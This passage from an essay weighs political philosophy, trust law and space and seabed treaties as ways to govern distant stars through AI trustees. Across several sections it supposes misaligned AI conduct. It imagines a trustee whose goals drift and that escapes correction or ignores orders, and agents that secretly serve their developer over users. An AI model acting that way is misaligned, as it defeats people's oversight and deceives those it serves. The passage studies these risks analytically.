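He also has reservations about leaving space to machines, because conscious AI may take longer to arrive than he expects and because crewed missions inspire young people to become scientists and engineers. He therefore wants human outposts on the Moon and Mars as well. The appeal of crewed missions suggests that many people do not yet identify with robots as he hopes they will.

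### The case that it is not

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that people who let others act for them politically had already lost something essential. In *Deputies or Representatives*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he describes citizens who would rather serve the state with their money than in person. They pay soldiers and name deputies so that they can stay at home. He warns that the soldiers eventually enslave the country and the representatives sell it. People who paid for a probe and left the rest to an AI trustee would likewise be giving money instead of serving in person and letting a deputy act for them.

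He argues that sovereignty consists of the general will, and that a will cannot be represented. The people either will something or they do not, and nobody else can will it for them. Deputies can therefore be only stewards, and any law that the people have not ratified in person is void. He thought the English were free only while they were electing Parliament.

But Rousseau makes an exception for executive power, which only applies the law. He thinks the people can and should have others exercise it for them. A defender of AI trustees could appeal to this exception if people on Earth ratified the mandate themselves and the trustee only carried it out, as a steward should.

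The reply works for a mandate with few gaps. But a distant trustee would have to fill many gaps itself, for instance by deciding whom to count as a person. It would then be making law, at least by Rousseau's definition, and he objected to giving a trustee such wide discretion.

Rousseau also doubted that a people could exercise its sovereignty unless the city was very small, so by his standard the citizens of every large modern democracy would not count as taking part in government. Anyone who thinks that Canadians take part in governing Canada already accepts that some representation counts, and has to explain why an AI trustee is different. The best answer is probably that Canadians can remove their representatives and stand for office themselves.

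American colonists made the narrower complaint that they could not be represented in a House of Commons to which they elected nobody. According to *Taxation Without Representation*, British officials held that each member of Parliament represented the whole empire, although only a small minority of property owners had elected him.

In *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* (1765), the Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany accepted that virtual representation worked for people in Birmingham or Leeds who had no vote, because anything that oppressed them would also fall on voters and members of Parliament. He rejected it for the colonies because a tax on America might not affect a single English voter.

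Dulany's test is hard for an AI trustee to pass. If the trustee cut off Earth's share of the star, it would lose nothing and might gain. An aligned trustee would still protect people on Earth because their welfare would be its goal, but that is a weaker safeguard than the one Dulany described. A member of Parliament who stopped caring about Birmingham would still have had to pay the same taxes as its residents. If a trustee's goals changed, nothing would be left to restrain it.

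The comparison with America fits settlers at another star better than it fits people on Earth. The colonists objected to distant people ruling their daily lives. A trustee at another star would not tax or police anyone on Earth, but any settlers there would live under a mandate written by strangers light-years away. Dulany accepted that Britain could regulate the colonies' trade without their consent but not tax them for revenue. Settlers might draw a similar line, accepting a ban on dangerous probes but resenting a duty to send a tenth of their output to Earth.

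The American colonists may not have been satisfied with seats in Parliament. Liberty Fund's *Thomas Whately and National Affection in Politics*, which discusses a British pamphlet from the dispute, interprets "no taxation without representation" as a demand for self-government, which even ample representation would not have met. People on Earth who wanted to govern a star themselves would have the same complaint about the best possible AI trustee.

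Virtual representation is easier to defend for those who cannot vote. In *The representative claim*, the political theorist Michael Saward (2006) notes that several writers have extended it to future generations and to non-human nature, often through the idea of stewardship. Most beneficiaries of a trust would be unborn at the launch, so virtual representation is all they could have then. That justification no longer applies once they are born and can speak for themselves.

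Carole Pateman's objection is that people who do not take part miss the education that participation provides. In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), she argues that this education is the main function of participation. People gain confidence and political skill by making decisions together, which prepares them to make more. A good political system therefore produces capable citizens as well as good policies. She uses "participation" to mean equal power over the outcome, so a trustee that invited comments from everyone on Earth and then did as it thought best would not be offering participation.

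On this view, people could be worse off with a trustee that made every decision perfectly than if they had made the decisions themselves and got some wrong. According to Turing Church, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi said at the 2025 colloquium that he was happy for machines to take over dull work such as laundry, but not activities that enrich people. Space travel lets astronauts exercise courage and perseverance, and people cannot exercise courage through a representative.

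Pateman's theory also contains a reply to the objection. She thought that people learn to participate mainly in places close to them, above all at work, and that national politics alone could not teach them enough. Having one vote in eight billion in a galactic assembly would teach ordinary people little. They would learn more by helping to run a hospital or a town on Earth, and a distant trustee need not interfere with that. People might still stop running anything if the trustee sent home good enough technology and advice, but that harm would come from dependence on machines on Earth, which could happen without settling space at all.

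### AI systems as stand-ins for voters

Some recent proposals would use AI to give people a say without taking much of their time. Liat Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) suggests giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate, which would read each proposed law and vote on it according to that citizen's preferences. Lavi presents this as a return to direct democracy, because citizens would no longer hand their power to politicians for years at a time.

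A trustee could carry such a bot for everyone on Earth and let the bots vote at the star without waiting for a reply from Earth. The bots would be delegates in the strict sense, and each person would have an equal vote. But the bots' information about their owners would be as old as the latest news to arrive from Earth.

Suppose public opinion on a yes-or-no question has a 1% chance of reversing each year. Bots that know what people thought n years ago will still match current opinion if it has since reversed an even number of times. The chance of that is:

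(1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2

At Proxima Centauri, where the news is 4.25 years old, the bots would be right about 96% of the time. At 100 light-years they would be right 57% of the time, little better than chance. If opinion had only a 0.1% chance of reversing each year, they would be right about 91% of the time at that distance. Bots would therefore work better for lasting convictions than for questions on which people were still making up their minds. A bot that predicted how its owner's views would change might do better, but it would be using its own judgment, like a trustee.

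*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a different approach that needs no data from citizens. It builds "digital twins" of political parties from the public records of individual lawmakers. The twins then deliberate with one another, which tests whether they can find common ground without losing the disagreements inside each party. The researchers judge the resulting statements by whether they are faithful to the record.

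Party twins would be much easier to send to a star than eight billion bots, and they would bring a range of human opinion to the trustee's decisions. But they would represent citizens only indirectly, through politicians whose records might not reflect what their voters wanted. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer have argued that bodies such as the World Trade Organization represent discourses, or shared ways of thinking about an issue, better than they represent people. The twins would probably do the same. They could stop a trustee from overlooking a point of view, though no citizen would have voted.

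Both proposals mainly concern having a say, and neither would satisfy Rousseau or Pateman. Suzanne Dovi, another political theorist, divides being present in politics into attending, speaking and voting. Lavi's bots would take over at least the reading and the voting. Owners who never checked on their bots would learn nothing from the process, however accurately the bots voted.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

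One way to separate facts from values here is to suppose that everyone agreed on the facts and then see who would still object.

Pateman rests the case for participation mainly on its effects on people, so her argument depends on whether taking decisions really develops them. She thought the evidence from workplaces was encouraging, but admitted that there was too little information about firms where workers took part at every level. The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin's argument at the colloquium also rests on a factual claim, that frontiers make people inventive because labour is scarce there. If people on Earth stayed just as capable and inventive under a trust, both objections to it would be much weaker.

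Dulany's argument is partly factual too, because it depends on whether the representative shares the burdens of the people represented. Whether a trustee would stay faithful and whether bots could predict opinions are also factual questions, even if nobody can answer them yet.

Rousseau would still object to a machine that predicted the people's decisions perfectly, because the people would not have made them. Mizrahi's point about courage would also still hold. Someone who wants to stand on another planet could reasonably be disappointed by a trustee's report, because it would only tell her about the experience she wants to have.

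Prisco predicts that AI systems will be conscious, which is a factual claim, though nobody has a reliable test for it. He also thinks people should learn to regard conscious machines as "us", but that is a value judgment no experiment could establish. In *The elephant at Starbase*, he says space enthusiasts can make peace with being left behind only by seeing the machines as persons. That may be good advice for them, but it is not evidence that the machines are persons.

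Prisco describes the deeper dispute in terms borrowed from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. "Terrans" put humanity first, while "Cosmists" care more about the flourishing of intelligence throughout the universe. De Garis expects the two sides to fight a war that kills billions, an outcome Prisco hopes to avoid. A Cosmist could be content with almost any trustee that filled space with thriving minds, and might see little need for it to serve Earth. A Terran would care a great deal about the trust's terms, and might still want to go in person. Better alignment would not satisfy that wish, but crewed settlements on the Moon and Mars could partly satisfy it while machines went on to the stars.

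## What do existing laws ask of those who act for humankind?

Someone drafting strict terms for a trust over a distant star could borrow many of them from existing law. Judges have worked for centuries on how to control people who hold property for others, and since 1919 governments have tried similar arrangements for former colonies, outer space and the deep seabed. Nobody wrote these rules for a machine, and many of them work only if a court or an inspector can reach the trustee.

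### What a private trustee owes

Most US states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. The Hawaii House of Representatives' *Relating to the Uniform Trust Code* (2021), a bill to adopt it, lists the rules that a trust's founder cannot override. Under these rules, the trustee must act in good faith and in the interests of the beneficiaries, and must answer their reasonable requests for information. Courts also keep their power to change or end the trust.

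The Massachusetts Legislature's *Duties and Powers* lists a trustee's main duties, including loyalty, prudent administration and a duty to inform and report. Loyalty means managing the property for the beneficiaries alone, and prudence, also called care, means managing it competently. A further duty, impartiality, would matter a great deal for a trustee at a distant star, because spending everything on people alive today would be unfair to those born later.

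The duty to report supports the others. As CALI's *Duty to Account and Inform* explains, beneficiaries can hold a trustee accountable only if they know what it must do and what it has done. If the accounts reveal a serious breach of trust, Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* (2025) lets a beneficiary ask a court to remove the trustee. Unfitness and persistent failure to run the trust effectively are also grounds for removal.

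| Rule | What the trustee could do unaided | What needs a court that can reach the trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the beneficiaries | Taking back whatever a disloyal trustee gained |
| Care | Manage the property competently | Making a careless trustee pay for losses |
| Accounting | Keep records and send reports | Forcing a silent trustee to report, or checking a false report |
| Removal | Resign and hand over the property | Replacing a trustee that refuses to go |
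| Time limit | Hand over the property on a fixed date | Making it do so |
| Change of a failed purpose | Follow a substitute purpose in the mandate | Choosing a new purpose and making the trustee accept it |

Courts do not usually monitor trusts. Under the Hawaii bill, a judge supervises a trust continuously only after making a special order, so in most cases somebody has to notice a problem and complain. A trustee who accepts a trust based in Hawaii submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. If the law allowed an AI system to be a trustee, it could accept such a trust before launch, and the courts would then have jurisdiction over it even though they could not physically reach it.

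Delay alone would make some of the procedures fail. A trustee that wants to move a trust's main place of administration must give the beneficiaries at least 60 days' notice, and a single objection ends its power to do so. If the trustee were 100 light-years away, the 60 days would end almost a century before the notice arrived.

### Trusts that outlast their purpose

Many legal systems limit how long private trusts can last, so that the dead do not control property indefinitely. Under the traditional English rule, every beneficiary's interest had to take effect within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. England now allows 125 years for most new trusts, while Florida allows 1,000 and South Dakota has no limit. If a probe flew to a star 100 light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light, an English trust created at launch would reach its limit an eighth of the way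 through the journey, and a Florida trust would reach its limit as the probe arrived.

Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, so founders who wanted to benefit everyone on Earth might try to create one. The trust would also have a public enforcer, because the Hawaii bill gives the state's attorney general the rights of a beneficiary in charitable trusts run from the state.

A charity's purpose can become obsolete before its money is spent. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left a fund to turn public opinion against slavery. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, and Jackson's relatives claimed the money. In 1867 a Massachusetts court instead directed it to the education of freed slaves under cy-près (roughly "as near as possible"), a doctrine that lets judges choose a new purpose close to the old one.

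A trustee might similarly arrive with orders to send home knowledge that people on Earth had since acquired. A court could choose the nearest useful purpose, but its ruling would take a century to arrive. The founders could instead give the trustee a ranked list of substitute purposes and say what evidence would justify moving to the next. This would work for failures they foresaw.

If no report can ever reach Earth, the founders could only create a purpose trust, which has no beneficiary able to enforce it. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) criticises the growth of purpose trusts on Earth because they put founders' wishes ahead of beneficiaries' rights and concentrate discretion in trustees. She recommends stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on the resources these trusts can hold. Nobody on Earth could oversee a trustee beyond signalling range, but the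 founders could build a time limit and a resource cap into it before launch.

### Can an AI system be a trustee today?

An AI almost certainly cannot be a trustee under existing law. The model code's definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies, governments and other legal or commercial entities, and software is none of these. *Legacy Planning Once Removed*, a podcast from the US law firm McGuireWoods, gives the same answer, noting that nobody can sue an AI program or hold it liable. Brown (2025), in the journal *Trusts & Trustees*, argues that a trustee's duties rule out an AI trustee even in principle. He would let AI do operational work while humans made the discretionary decisions, but that division would be very hard to maintain at another star.

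Some American legislators want to make the exclusion explicit. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine states have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have legal personhood, consciousness or moral status. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars state and local bodies from recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence or in "an astronomical object", which would cover both an AI trustee and a star it governed.

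Founders could get around the problem by appointing a trust company on Earth and treating the AI system as its equipment. The company would hold legal title, and beneficiaries could sue it. But its authority would be almost entirely formal, since the AI system would make the decisions. An Ohio bill would block a related approach by barring AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission.

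England, by contrast, may eventually grant AI systems legal personality. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, expects governments to consider the idea increasingly as AI improves. The commission doubts that any present system is advanced enough. One reason to consider it is that an AI system might cause harm for which "no natural or legal person is liable" (Law Commission paper, quoted in Legal Cheek, 2025).

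The legal scholar Simon Chesterman accepts that most legal systems could create a new kind of legal person for AI, but finds the arguments for doing so insufficient. Personhood would give the beneficiaries of a distant AI trustee someone to sue, but if they won, everything the trustee controlled would still be at its distant star.

### Placing the duties on developers

Other writers would place legal duties on the companies that make AI systems rather than on the systems themselves. They draw on the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees, doctors and lawyers who must put someone else's interests first.

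Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies fiduciary law to AI assistants that people use for months or years. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, the user cannot check that control, and the user comes to rely on the developer's judgment. In Lange's view, the developer is a fiduciary because it builds an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites the user's trust. The developer's unchecked control and the user's reliance would not be enough on their own, since an employer can have similar power over an employee.

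He derives four duties from this:

- Loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interests, such as keeping users online, ahead of theirs.
- Care requires it to look for harms that users cannot see, including those that build up slowly.
- Candour requires it to tell users what they are relying on, and to warn them before changing it.
- Good faith requires it to use its control only for purposes that users have accepted.

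A fiduciary can breach these duties without hurting anyone. In Lange's example, a trustee invests the fund in a venture from which she profits personally. She is disloyal even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on the judgment of someone with a conflict of interest. The duty of good faith is stricter. A developer who redesigns an assistant for the users' own good, without their agreement, breaches it even if the developer is right about what is good for them. By the same reasoning, a benevolent AI trustee that redistributed a star's output more fairly than its mandate allowed would act in bad faith.

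Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, makes a similar case for chatbots designed to seem like trusted advisers. A chatbot could now favour an advertiser over its user without saying so. Under a fiduciary standard, it would have to disclose the conflict or refuse to advise. Critics might object that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and that nobody expects loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that hammers do not act as confidants, and that the law could impose the duty on the companies behind the chatbots anyway.

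*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) examines AI systems that buy and sell for people. Under the law of agency, an agent given vague instructions may do whatever it reasonably understands the task to need. For example, an agent told to spend up to $100 on an urgent delivery may choose any suitable courier if none is named, but if it spends $150 without authority, it owes the other $50. Human agents have a reason to be careful because courts can impose financial and even criminal penalties on them, but software does not face those penalties.

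Riedl and Desai find that AI developers have paid too little attention to two parts of agency law, one of which is loyalty. A shopping agent might buy a $450 record player instead of an identical one at $425 because the agent's developer has a deal with the seller. A buyer who had set a limit of $500 would be satisfied and never learn that he had lost $25. People on Earth would be just as easy to fool if a trustee's developer had arranged for a small part of the star's output to go elsewhere.

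The other is disclosure to third parties. An agent must reveal whom it represents, or the other side can hold the agent itself to the bargain. If a trustee made a treaty with a neighbouring settlement, the neighbours would need to know whether they were dealing with Earth or only with the machine, and how far its authority went. Safeguards used on Earth, such as a shop checking a buyer's credit card or a bank reversing a mistaken payment, would not work across 100 light-years.

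### When no developer is in reach

Lange's duties fall on whoever controls the system, and are split if control is split. The developer of an AI trustee would owe all four while building it, and would still owe some after launch if the company could send updates. But few companies last for centuries. Once the developer had closed, or the trustee had gone beyond signalling range, no person or company would have the control that the duties depend on.

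The closest case today to a distant trustee is an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Lange leaves open whether fiduciary duties then fall on the original developer, the person who runs the model or nobody. A distant trustee would be such a model with nobody else running it.

That would put nearly all the legal pressure before launch. Fiduciary law offers three ways to deal with a conflict of interest: remove it, keep it from influencing decisions, or stop the activity. The second usually takes continuing work, such as independent reviews and audits inside the company, which would end when the company did. A developer with a stake in how the trustee behaved should therefore give up the stake before launch or not build the trustee. Courts could enforce this because the developer and its records would still be on Earth. After launch, loyalty and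 candour would be features of the machine's design, and the beneficiaries would depend on its alignment.

### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Governments also have duties under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*), which sets no limit on how far from Earth it applies. The 1979 Moon Agreement covers only the solar system, and few countries have joined it.

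Article I makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and requires countries to carry them out for the benefit of all. This comes close to naming beneficiaries, but the treaty appoints no trustee and gives nobody a definite share. LegaCarta, a guide to international treaties, argues that the preamble's phrase "the common interest of all mankind" supports claims to full participation in decisions about space. But the articles themselves don't give any country a vote on what the others do. They give every country free access to celestial bodies, which is of little use to countries that cannot get there.

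Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars any nation from appropriating any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. A trustee that took a star for the citizens of one country would plainly break this rule. Founders who claimed the star for everyone on Earth could argue that their claim was not national. That argument is untested, and other governments might reasonably ask who had authorised the founders to speak for them. AI 2040's scheme of tradable claims to galaxies would probably need a new treaty.

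Governments disagree about whether the ban covers mined materials. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract from asteroids, on the theory that mining a place is different from owning it. That distinction is reasonable for a few tons of ore but means little if a trustee dismantles a whole planet, because nothing remains for anyone else to use.

Article V calls astronauts "envoys of mankind" but gives them no power to negotiate or decide for anyone. It requires governments to help them in an emergency and to return them safely if they land in another country. It does not mention machines.

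The treaty could also obstruct the nightwatchman scheme. Article IV forbids military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies, and a nightwatchman would need to be stronger than everyone else at its star combined. Its designers could describe it as a police force, but governments that distrusted whoever built it would probably regard it as an army.

### Can a government supervise a probe at another star?

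Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires a government to authorise its companies' activities in space and to keep them under "continuing supervision". This clause would not apply if a government launched a probe itself, but the government would still be responsible for ensuring that the mission complied with the treaty.

The treaty does not define supervision. If it only means reading reports and sending instructions, a government could supervise a trustee 100 light-years away, because reports could arrive every day even if each were a century old. If it means being able to stop a violation before it does much harm, even Proxima Centauri is too far away for violations that develop in less than eight and a half years, the time it would take for a report to reach Earth and an instruction to get back. The stricter meaning fits the rest of the treaty better. Article VIII lets the country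 that registered a spacecraft keep "jurisdiction and control" over it, and Article VII makes the launching country pay for damage it does to other countries. If a trustee were so far away that its reports could never reach Earth, a government could not supervise it in either sense.

A government might try to meet the duty by putting a supervisor on board. Governments already let private organisations inspect ships on their behalf, but they can dismiss an inspector who does the job badly, which they could not do with an onboard supervisor. A government that took the duty seriously would have to refuse permission for any trustee it could not correct in time, or persuade other countries to accept an onboard supervisor.

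Whatever they agreed might not last as long as the flight. An amendment binds only the countries that accept it, and any country can leave the treaty a year after giving notice. A government could license a probe, promise to supervise it, and withdraw from the treaty before the probe left the outer solar system.

A similar duty applies at sea. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, a country that sponsors a company's seabed mining must ensure that the company follows the rules. In 2011 a chamber of the sea tribunal in Hamburg advised that the country must take all reasonable steps to prevent violations, with more care for riskier activities, but is not answerable for every violation that occurs. By that standard, a government could lawfully send out a trustee that later went wrong, provided that it had taken enough care beforehand. Since the government could do so little after launch,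 it would have to do a great deal of testing first.

### The seabed as humanity's property

Unlike the Outer Space Treaty, the same convention appointed a body to act for humankind. The minerals on the deep seabed beyond national waters are "the common heritage of mankind", and all rights to them are "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". That body, the International Seabed Authority, opened in Jamaica in 1994. It awards mining contracts, can inspect the work and must share the benefits fairly among countries.

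One of the International Seabed Authority's rules would suit a distant trust. A company that wants to explore for metal-rich nodules can offer the Authority an area large enough for two mines, divided into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority keeps one half for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise, and the company gets the other. Since the company does not know which half it will get, it has little reason to divide the area unfairly. An AI trustee entitled to a share of its star's planets could divide them in the same way and let people on Earth choose. At a distance of 100 light-years, sending the proposal and receiving an answer would take 200 years, but the planets would change little in that time.

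The International Seabed Authority has had trouble controlling miners who are only a few days away by ship. In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The Authority missed the deadline and had still not adopted the rules when its 2025 meetings ended. Around 40 governments wanted a pause or a ban on mining, mostly because scientists know little about life on the deep seabed.

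In March 2025 The Metals Company announced it would seek a permit from the United States instead. The United States has never joined the convention, and a 1980 law lets its ocean agency, NOAA, license seabed mining in international waters. In April President Trump ordered the agency to speed up its procedures, and five days later the company's US subsidiary applied. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no country could mine the common heritage on its own. In July the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights together, and The Metals Company filed a new application under the revised rules.

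The United States holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, and that a treaty cannot take it away from a country that never signed. Many other governments reply that the common heritage principle now binds everyone. Either way, the Authority can directly control only those who accept it or want something from it. It has some influence over The Metals Company because it could end the exploration contracts held by the company's subsidiaries. Similarly, a founder who disliked one country's conditions for an interstellar probe could look for a country with weaker ones, and would need no further permits once the probe had left.

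The Authority also has a conflict of interest, because it must protect the seabed from mining but would collect royalties if mining went ahead. An AI trustee that kept part of a star's output for its own running costs would have a milder version of this conflict, since it would benefit from developing places that its beneficiaries might prefer to leave alone.

### A trustee that would not leave

Governments have also held whole peoples in trust. After the First World War, the victors divided Germany's colonies and parts of the Ottoman Empire among themselves as "mandates" of the League of Nations. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the well-being of the inhabitants as "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1920.

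Oversight depended mostly on what the trustee reported. South Africa sent the League a report every year, and a commission in Geneva examined it. The commission did not visit the territory, and inhabitants had to send complaints about South Africa through the South African government. In 1922 the Bondelswarts, a people in the south, resisted a heavy tax on dogs. South African forces bombed them and killed about 100 people. The commission criticised South Africa but could not punish or replace it.

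The United Nations improved the system after 1945. It placed 11 territories under a new trusteeship scheme, sent missions to inspect them and accepted petitions directly from the inhabitants. By 1994 all 11 had become independent or joined another state. South Africa refused to bring South West Africa into the scheme. It stopped sending reports and extended apartheid, its system of racial segregation, to the territory.

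The inhabitants of South West Africa could not sue South Africa at the World Court over its rule there, because only states can bring cases. Ethiopia and Liberia sued in 1960. Six years later the judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote dismissed the case on the ground that the two countries had no legal right of their own at stake. A trust for everyone on Earth could fail in the same way unless its founders specified who could enforce it. American trust law allows a person to be appointed to enforce a trust that has a purpose but no beneficiaries.

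The UN General Assembly then ended the mandate, and in 1971 the World Court advised that it had been entitled to do so. The mandate had no clause for removing the trustee, but the Court held that a party can normally end an agreement after a serious breach, and that the missing clause did not take this right away. Removal did not need South Africa's consent either, because requiring it would have let the wrongdoer block the remedy. The judges concluded by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to leave.

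Other countries had to treat South Africa's rule as illegal and avoid dealings that implied otherwise. But the Court did not want this to harm the inhabitants, so South African officials' registrations of births, deaths and marriages would remain valid. If people on Earth disowned an AI trustee, they would need a similar exception for any settlers who depended on its records, air and power.

South Africa stayed in Namibia for another 19 years, until the territory became independent in 1990 after a long war and negotiations that also covered the withdrawal of Cuban troops from neighbouring Angola. The Court's opinion strengthened the case against South Africa, but the country left only after people made it difficult to stay. They could do so because South Africa needed trade and feared isolation. A trustee that controlled a whole star would need neither trade nor approval from Earth.

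Nauru obtained a different remedy. Australia administered the island under a UN trusteeship, on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, while a commission of the three governments mined its phosphate and left much of the land unusable. Nauru became independent in 1968 and sued Australia in 1989. The Court ruled in 1992 that it could hear the case, and the next year Australia agreed to pay 107 million Australian dollars to settle it.

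Nauru succeeded partly because its former trustee still existed, had money and accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Founders could give the beneficiaries of a distant star some of the same protection by leaving assets on Earth. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a court can require a trustee to provide a bond, a guarantee that pays the beneficiaries if the trustee fails in its duties. A court could enforce a bond held on Earth however far away the trustee was. The bond could compensate beneficiaries for part of their losses, but it would not deter a trustee that did not care about losing the bond.

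## Whose agreement is needed, and who should benefit?

A bond can compensate beneficiaries only if somebody has decided who they are, and the founders of a trust may not be able to decide that for everyone on Earth. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether one party has a right to exercise power over others. Even a trustee that never made a mistake could pass some of these tests and fail others.

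### Consent and voting

The strictest test is actual consent, which requires everyone subject to an authority to have agreed to it. Suppose the founders asked only governments, and each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that all would agree is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. If the founders asked eight billion people one by one, some would certainly refuse, and people born after the launch could not answer.

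Even unanimous consent might not be enough. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz 2003) compares consenting to a wicked government with promising to do something atrocious, because neither creates the obligation it normally would. So if everyone on Earth voted for a trustee that would fill a star system with suffering minds, their votes would not make the trustee legitimate.

Democratic authorisation requires a fair procedure, not unanimity. Hershovitz points out that a patient does not mind how her doctor reached a decision as long as it is right, but citizens object when a government decides behind closed doors, even if it decides well. Governments shape people's lives, so taking part in politics helps people to direct their own. Nobody is a recognised expert on moral questions, so giving everyone a say respects them as equals. People without a voice may also become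 alienated or resigned.

A worldwide vote before launch would bring some of these benefits, but it could not settle who was entitled to vote. Later votes could amend the mandate, but few voters would live to see the results. A 20-year-old who votes for a change and lives to 80 will learn the result only if the star is within 30 light-years. A people could still control a more distant trustee, but only over several generations.

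### Doing better by obeying

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's own will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that an authority is normally legitimate for a person if she will act more in line with the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself what to do. In one of Hershovitz's examples, a sick man who knows nothing about medicine does best to take what his doctor prescribes, so the doctor has authority over which medicine he takes. The same doctor might have no such authority over a patient who is also a doctor.

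Raz adds the condition that the question must be one where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. A person on Earth has good reason to let a trustee choose the alloy for a factory 100 light-years away, but she might prefer to decide for herself what the star there should be used for, even if she gets it wrong. By Raz's standard, the trustee could have authority over the choice of alloy but not over the use of the star.

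People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that they can often know this. They may have reason only to act as if an authority were legitimate, not to believe that it is. They may also be unable to weigh better results against the value of deciding for themselves, or to say exactly what a better result would be.

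These doubts are more serious when the only evidence is a century-old report by the trustee itself. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of governance have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have comparable minds. A voter can usually follow a minister's reasoning, at least with help, but she might not be able to follow a superintelligence's.

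But if people on Earth had overwhelming evidence that their trustee served them perfectly, it would pass Raz's test on every matter where they cared more about the result than about deciding for themselves.

### The kindly master

The same trustee could fail a test from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. Pettit imagines someone whose choices are all open doors, with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, that person can go only where he allows. Roman republicans likewise considered slaves with kind masters unfree.

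Imagine two trustees that make the same decisions for 1,000 years, all of them good. People on Earth can overrule the first. The second could ignore any order it disliked, but it never receives one. Both satisfy Raz's main condition equally well, because the results are identical. On Pettit's view, only the second dominates people, and making it kinder would not change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that republicans want to reduce a master's power over others, which is different from improving his character.

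In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this argument to superintelligence. He compares people living under a friendly superintelligence to pets, which are still pets even if their owners are kind. The philosopher Morgan Luck disagrees. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, he argues that people need not be less free under a powerful agent that gives them as much freedom as possible while remaining able to interfere for the right reasons. He does not claim that creating such an agent would be good.

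A contributor to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online discussion, goes further and questions why anyone would bind a benevolent superintelligence with rules, since fixed rules sometimes give bad results and the machine could make the right exception every time.

Neither reply would persuade a republican, because a kind master might also interfere only for good reasons. But both replies raise the question of how much freedom from domination is worth. Someone could reasonably accept a master to avoid a catastrophe that nobody else could prevent.

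Distance also weakens the comparison with pets. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes a choice as a set of options that are up to the person choosing. Almost nothing at a star 100 light-years away was ever up to people on Earth. If the trustee stopped sending them knowledge, they would lose a benefit, but they could speak, work, worship and vote as before. The trustee would dominate them far more if they relied on its knowledge to run their hospitals and power stations, or if it could attack them. Founders could prevent much of the domination by keeping Earth self-sufficient and well defended, even if they could not control the trustee.

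Republicans disagree about what kind of control is necessary. Some think power is acceptable if rules or goals known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which has wide discretion but must pursue publicly known goals by permitted means. Others think the people concerned must control the power themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her only because she told him to.

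A trustee with a public mandate might resemble the Federal Reserve, if its alignment constrained it as reliably as a law enforced by courts. It would also resemble Bob to its founders, who would have given it the keys. But people born centuries later would not have done so, and on the stricter view they would therefore need the power to change its instructions. Pettit thinks people must be able to amend the framework through which they control their government, with safeguards that stop any group from using an amendment to gain power over the rest.

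Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* compares theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits, its merits or its relation to people's wills. He argues that only popular control keeps people from being dominated. On that view, an AI trustee beyond anyone's control would leave people dominated, even if it offered the benefits and merits that the other theories require.

### The state as a fiduciary

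The legal scholars Evan Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle have a theory closer to the law of trusts. They argue that a state is a fiduciary for the people subject to its power, who are vulnerable to it and cannot exercise public power themselves. The state does not need their consent, just as a parent does not need a child's, but it must govern on their behalf, treat them as equals, and neither dominate them nor use them merely as a means to others' ends. They also think states owe some duties to humanity as a whole.

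This theory could support a trust for people who never agreed to it, but it would also limit the founders' freedom to choose the beneficiaries. Because a trustee's duty comes from holding power over people, a trustee that governed settlers would owe that duty to them, even if its mandate was to serve people near Earth.

The table shows how four of the tests apply to people whom the founders might overlook. It assumes that the trustee serves Earth perfectly.

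| Person | Actual consent | Democratic authorisation | Raz's service conception | Pettit's non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
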